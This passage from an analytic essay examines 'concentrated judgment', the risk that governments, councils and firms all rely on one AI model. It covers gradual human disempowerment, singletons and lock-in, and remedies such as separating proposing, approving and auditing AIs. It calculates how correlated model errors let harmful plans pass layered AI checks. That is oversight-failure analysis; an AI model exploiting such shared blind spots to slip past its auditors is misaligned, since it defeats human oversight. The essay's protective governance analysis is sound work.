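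An organization can also have a serious supplier problem without concentrated judgment. A bank could rent five very different models from one cloud company and have its loan officers challenge each model's advice. Its judgment would be dispersed, but a single billing dispute could remove all five models at once.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without a dramatic event such as a seizure of power or runaway AI. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to do so.

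On this account, the loss can happen without anyone planning it. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind. The effects spread because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be practically irreversible and that aligning each AI system separately would not prevent it.

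The two risks overlap when judgment becomes concentrated gradually, without anyone choosing it. For example, the delegates to an assembly could all come to rely on one AI. One AI could also take over the work of a whole government and leave citizens with little influence over it.

But gradual disempowerment can happen without concentrated judgment. Thousands of different AI systems, built by rival companies and constantly disagreeing, could together push people out of the economy. Judgment would then be widely dispersed, but among AI systems rather than people. Judgment can also be concentrated while people remain economically necessary. Mao's China depended entirely on human labour, yet officials told Mao what he wanted to hear. Making people economically necessary again would therefore protect citizens from being ignored, but it would not ensure that a leader hears a second opinion.

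### Ordinary bad governance

The most serious objection is that concentrated judgment is a familiar problem. Boards, auditors, courts and second chambers exist because earlier generations learned the danger of having nobody who can contradict the person in charge. On this view, the mayor's city just had a poor constitution, and a separate name for its problem adds nothing.

In human leaders, concentrated judgment is mostly a kind of bad governance and does not need a new field of study. The remedies that Nissan's committee proposed, such as an outside director as board chair and a safe route for whistleblowers, are part of ordinary corporate governance. Concentrated judgment is still worth distinguishing from corruption and incompetence, because the usual remedies for those would not have saved the city, where the mayor was honest, her staff were able, and an auditor would have found every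 payment in order.

AI adds a problem that good governance inside each organisation cannot fix. Each of the thousand councils that rely on one model could have a careful board, an independent auditor and a rule that a person must approve every decision. But if the auditors consult the same model, no council's own records would reveal a shared mistake, because the mistake comes from the model they all use.

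*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes organisational failures with a similar structure, in which each department makes choices that look reasonable but together make the organisation unsafe, without a malicious person or a misaligned AI. It also notes that dividing responsibility can provide effective checks if everyone's role is clear. As the example of the thousand councils shows, the people in those roles must also not all rely on the same source of judgment. Someone outside the councils, such as a national inspector, would have to ask which models they use and test those models for shared errors.

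### When one decision-maker lasts

Most of the harms so far are recoverable, since a company can go bankrupt, a country can change its ruler, and a city can raise its wall. The most serious worry is concentration that nobody can undo. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a powerful AI.

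Bostrom saw advantages in such an order. Rival powers may build dangerous weapons because each fears the others will, even though all would prefer that nobody did. A singleton could end arms races and wars and enforce a ban on a technology that could destroy everyone. It could also reduce a slower danger, that long competition favours whatever spreads fastest over what makes life worth living. He also recognised that a bad singleton could be a disaster.

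A singleton need not concentrate judgment. A world parliament with strong courts and a free press would be a singleton, and many people would contribute to its decisions. But ten rival states that all followed the same AI model would concentrate judgment without forming a singleton. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) draws a related distinction in a map of how AI might develop. An AI that acts on an impersonal system of values leads to "The Singleton", a single AI that obeys its operator leads to "The World State", and a few AIs that obey their operators lead to "Power Concentration".

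Whether a singleton would make the world safer depends largely on whether it could correct itself. Suppose rival powers have a 25% chance of destroying one another. A singleton would remove that danger but has a 40% chance of adopting a ruinous plan, and both disasters are equally bad. If nobody can reverse the plan, rivalry is safer. If people inside the singleton could notice and reverse half of the ruinous plans, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%, and the singleton would be safer. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest when judgment inside it is dispersed.

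In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu offers a historical argument against relying on a single dominant power. He observes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them, and that restraint took hold after others acquired them. This is one case, from the end of a world war, and the United States in 1945 was not a singleton, since it was fighting an enemy that had not surrendered. The example suggests that an unrivalled power may use force more freely, but it is weak evidence about a world with no rivals left to fight.

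Lasting control could also fix one set of values in place. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) asks what would have happened if developers had trained AI systems in the 1960s, when many people would have seen no problem with moral defects that are obvious today. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future. It describes drawbacks of diversity as well as benefits, such as moral trade, in which groups with different priorities each give way on what matters less to them.

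None of this proves that concentrated judgment would end in permanent disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and it sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of getting it back. Delegating decisions to an AI, depending on it or losing control for a time does not meet that test.

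The flooded city shows that concentrated judgment can do serious harm, but it fails this stricter test because the survivors can replace the mayor. To show that the harm would be permanent, someone would have to explain why correction would fail everywhere. Perhaps the courts and newspapers would use the same model as the government, people would forget how to do the work themselves, and no independent country would be left to show what a different policy achieves. Each of these is possible but needs its own evidence, and nobody yet has that evidence for the world as a whole.

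Spreading AI as widely as possible is not necessarily safer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges that keeping powerful systems in a few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism but could worsen inequalities of power. This trade-off is less severe for judgment than for power, because a government could restrict who may run a dangerous system and still require several independent groups to agree before anyone uses it.

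### Which remedies reach concentrated judgment

James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", could restrain people who seek power. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that AI makes the problem worse because governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and may soon need much less of it. Ball works for OpenAI but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He wants a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest, rather than maximum decentralisation.

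A balance of power protects against bad judgment only if the bodies that hold power also think for themselves. A council with a legal right to stop the sea wall would have helped the city if its members had asked their own engineers, but they would have approved a five-metre wall if they had asked the mayor's AI.

Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, asks in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (2026) what happens when one algorithm sets its own rules, carries them out and decides whether the results are acceptable. He argues for separating these powers, much as constitutions separate making laws, enforcing them and judging disputes. In a company, one AI might propose a purchase, another approve it and a third audit the result.

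The value of such a design depends on how often the systems in its three roles make the same mistakes. Suppose each would miss a given kind of harmful plan 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, one such plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If they instead share a single verdict in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as among the nine AI judges tested earlier, and about 4% of the harmful plans get through. If the three are copies of one model, with errors correlated at 0.9, about 9% get through, compared with 10% for a single AI.

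Separating roles still helps when the same model fills all of them. The approving AI can work from different documents than the proposing AI, so that one forged invoice does not deceive both. A record of who proposed and who approved also makes mistakes easier to trace. The auditor should see what happened before it reads the proposer's reasons, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to the same conclusion.

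*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes the broadest design. It argues that lawmakers are wrong to treat advanced AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because some systems already shape information and settle outcomes much as institutions do. It would treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, based on what they do and without making them persons. It traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic power, power over knowledge, power over the stories people believe, legal authority and physical force.

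Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on federal constitutions, in which many centres of authority would each hold some power and check the others, and the balance could shift as AI changes. Federal systems also help with judgment. If one state regulates AI doctors badly and its neighbour does it well, people can compare the two, which they can't do in a country with a single rule. But people learn little from the comparison if officials in every state draft their rules with the same model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies, where institutions able to share power already exist.

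Treating AI as a single actor may even hide the problem. Two countries could have the same balance between the state, businesses, the people and AI, while one used twenty models that made different mistakes and the other used only one model. An organisation would have to measure how correlated its models' errors are to know how concentrated its judgment is.

| Remedy | Danger it mainly addresses | Does it address concentrated judgment itself? | What it can leave in place |
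|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the AI | AI with bad goals | Only if the AI also learns to seek other opinions | Honest mistakes and badly chosen aims |
| Competition law and rules for critical suppliers | Dependence on a few companies | Only indirectly, for example through fallbacks that keep people in practice | Rival models with the same errors |
| Limits on executive power | Seizure of power | Yes, if those who hold a veto judge for themselves | Councils and courts that consult the leader's AI |
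| Varied models | Shared error | Partly | Mistakes that all the models learned from similar data |
| Separate AIs to propose, approve and audit | An AI that judges its own work | Partly, and hardly at all if they are copies of one model | Blind spots common to all three |
| Federalised design | Too much power in one actor | Yes, if the centres use different sources of judgment | Decisions that only one authority can make |
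| Independent experts with a right to delay | Undetected mistakes by the main decider | Yes | Errors the experts share, and the cost of delay |

Competition law may not prevent these effects, so they need separate checking. It restrains mergers, cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, which can keep several AI companies in business. But customers may still all choose the most accurate product, or rival companies may train on the same data. The thousand councils could then end up with one judgment about their bridges, even if the regulator had fully preserved competition.
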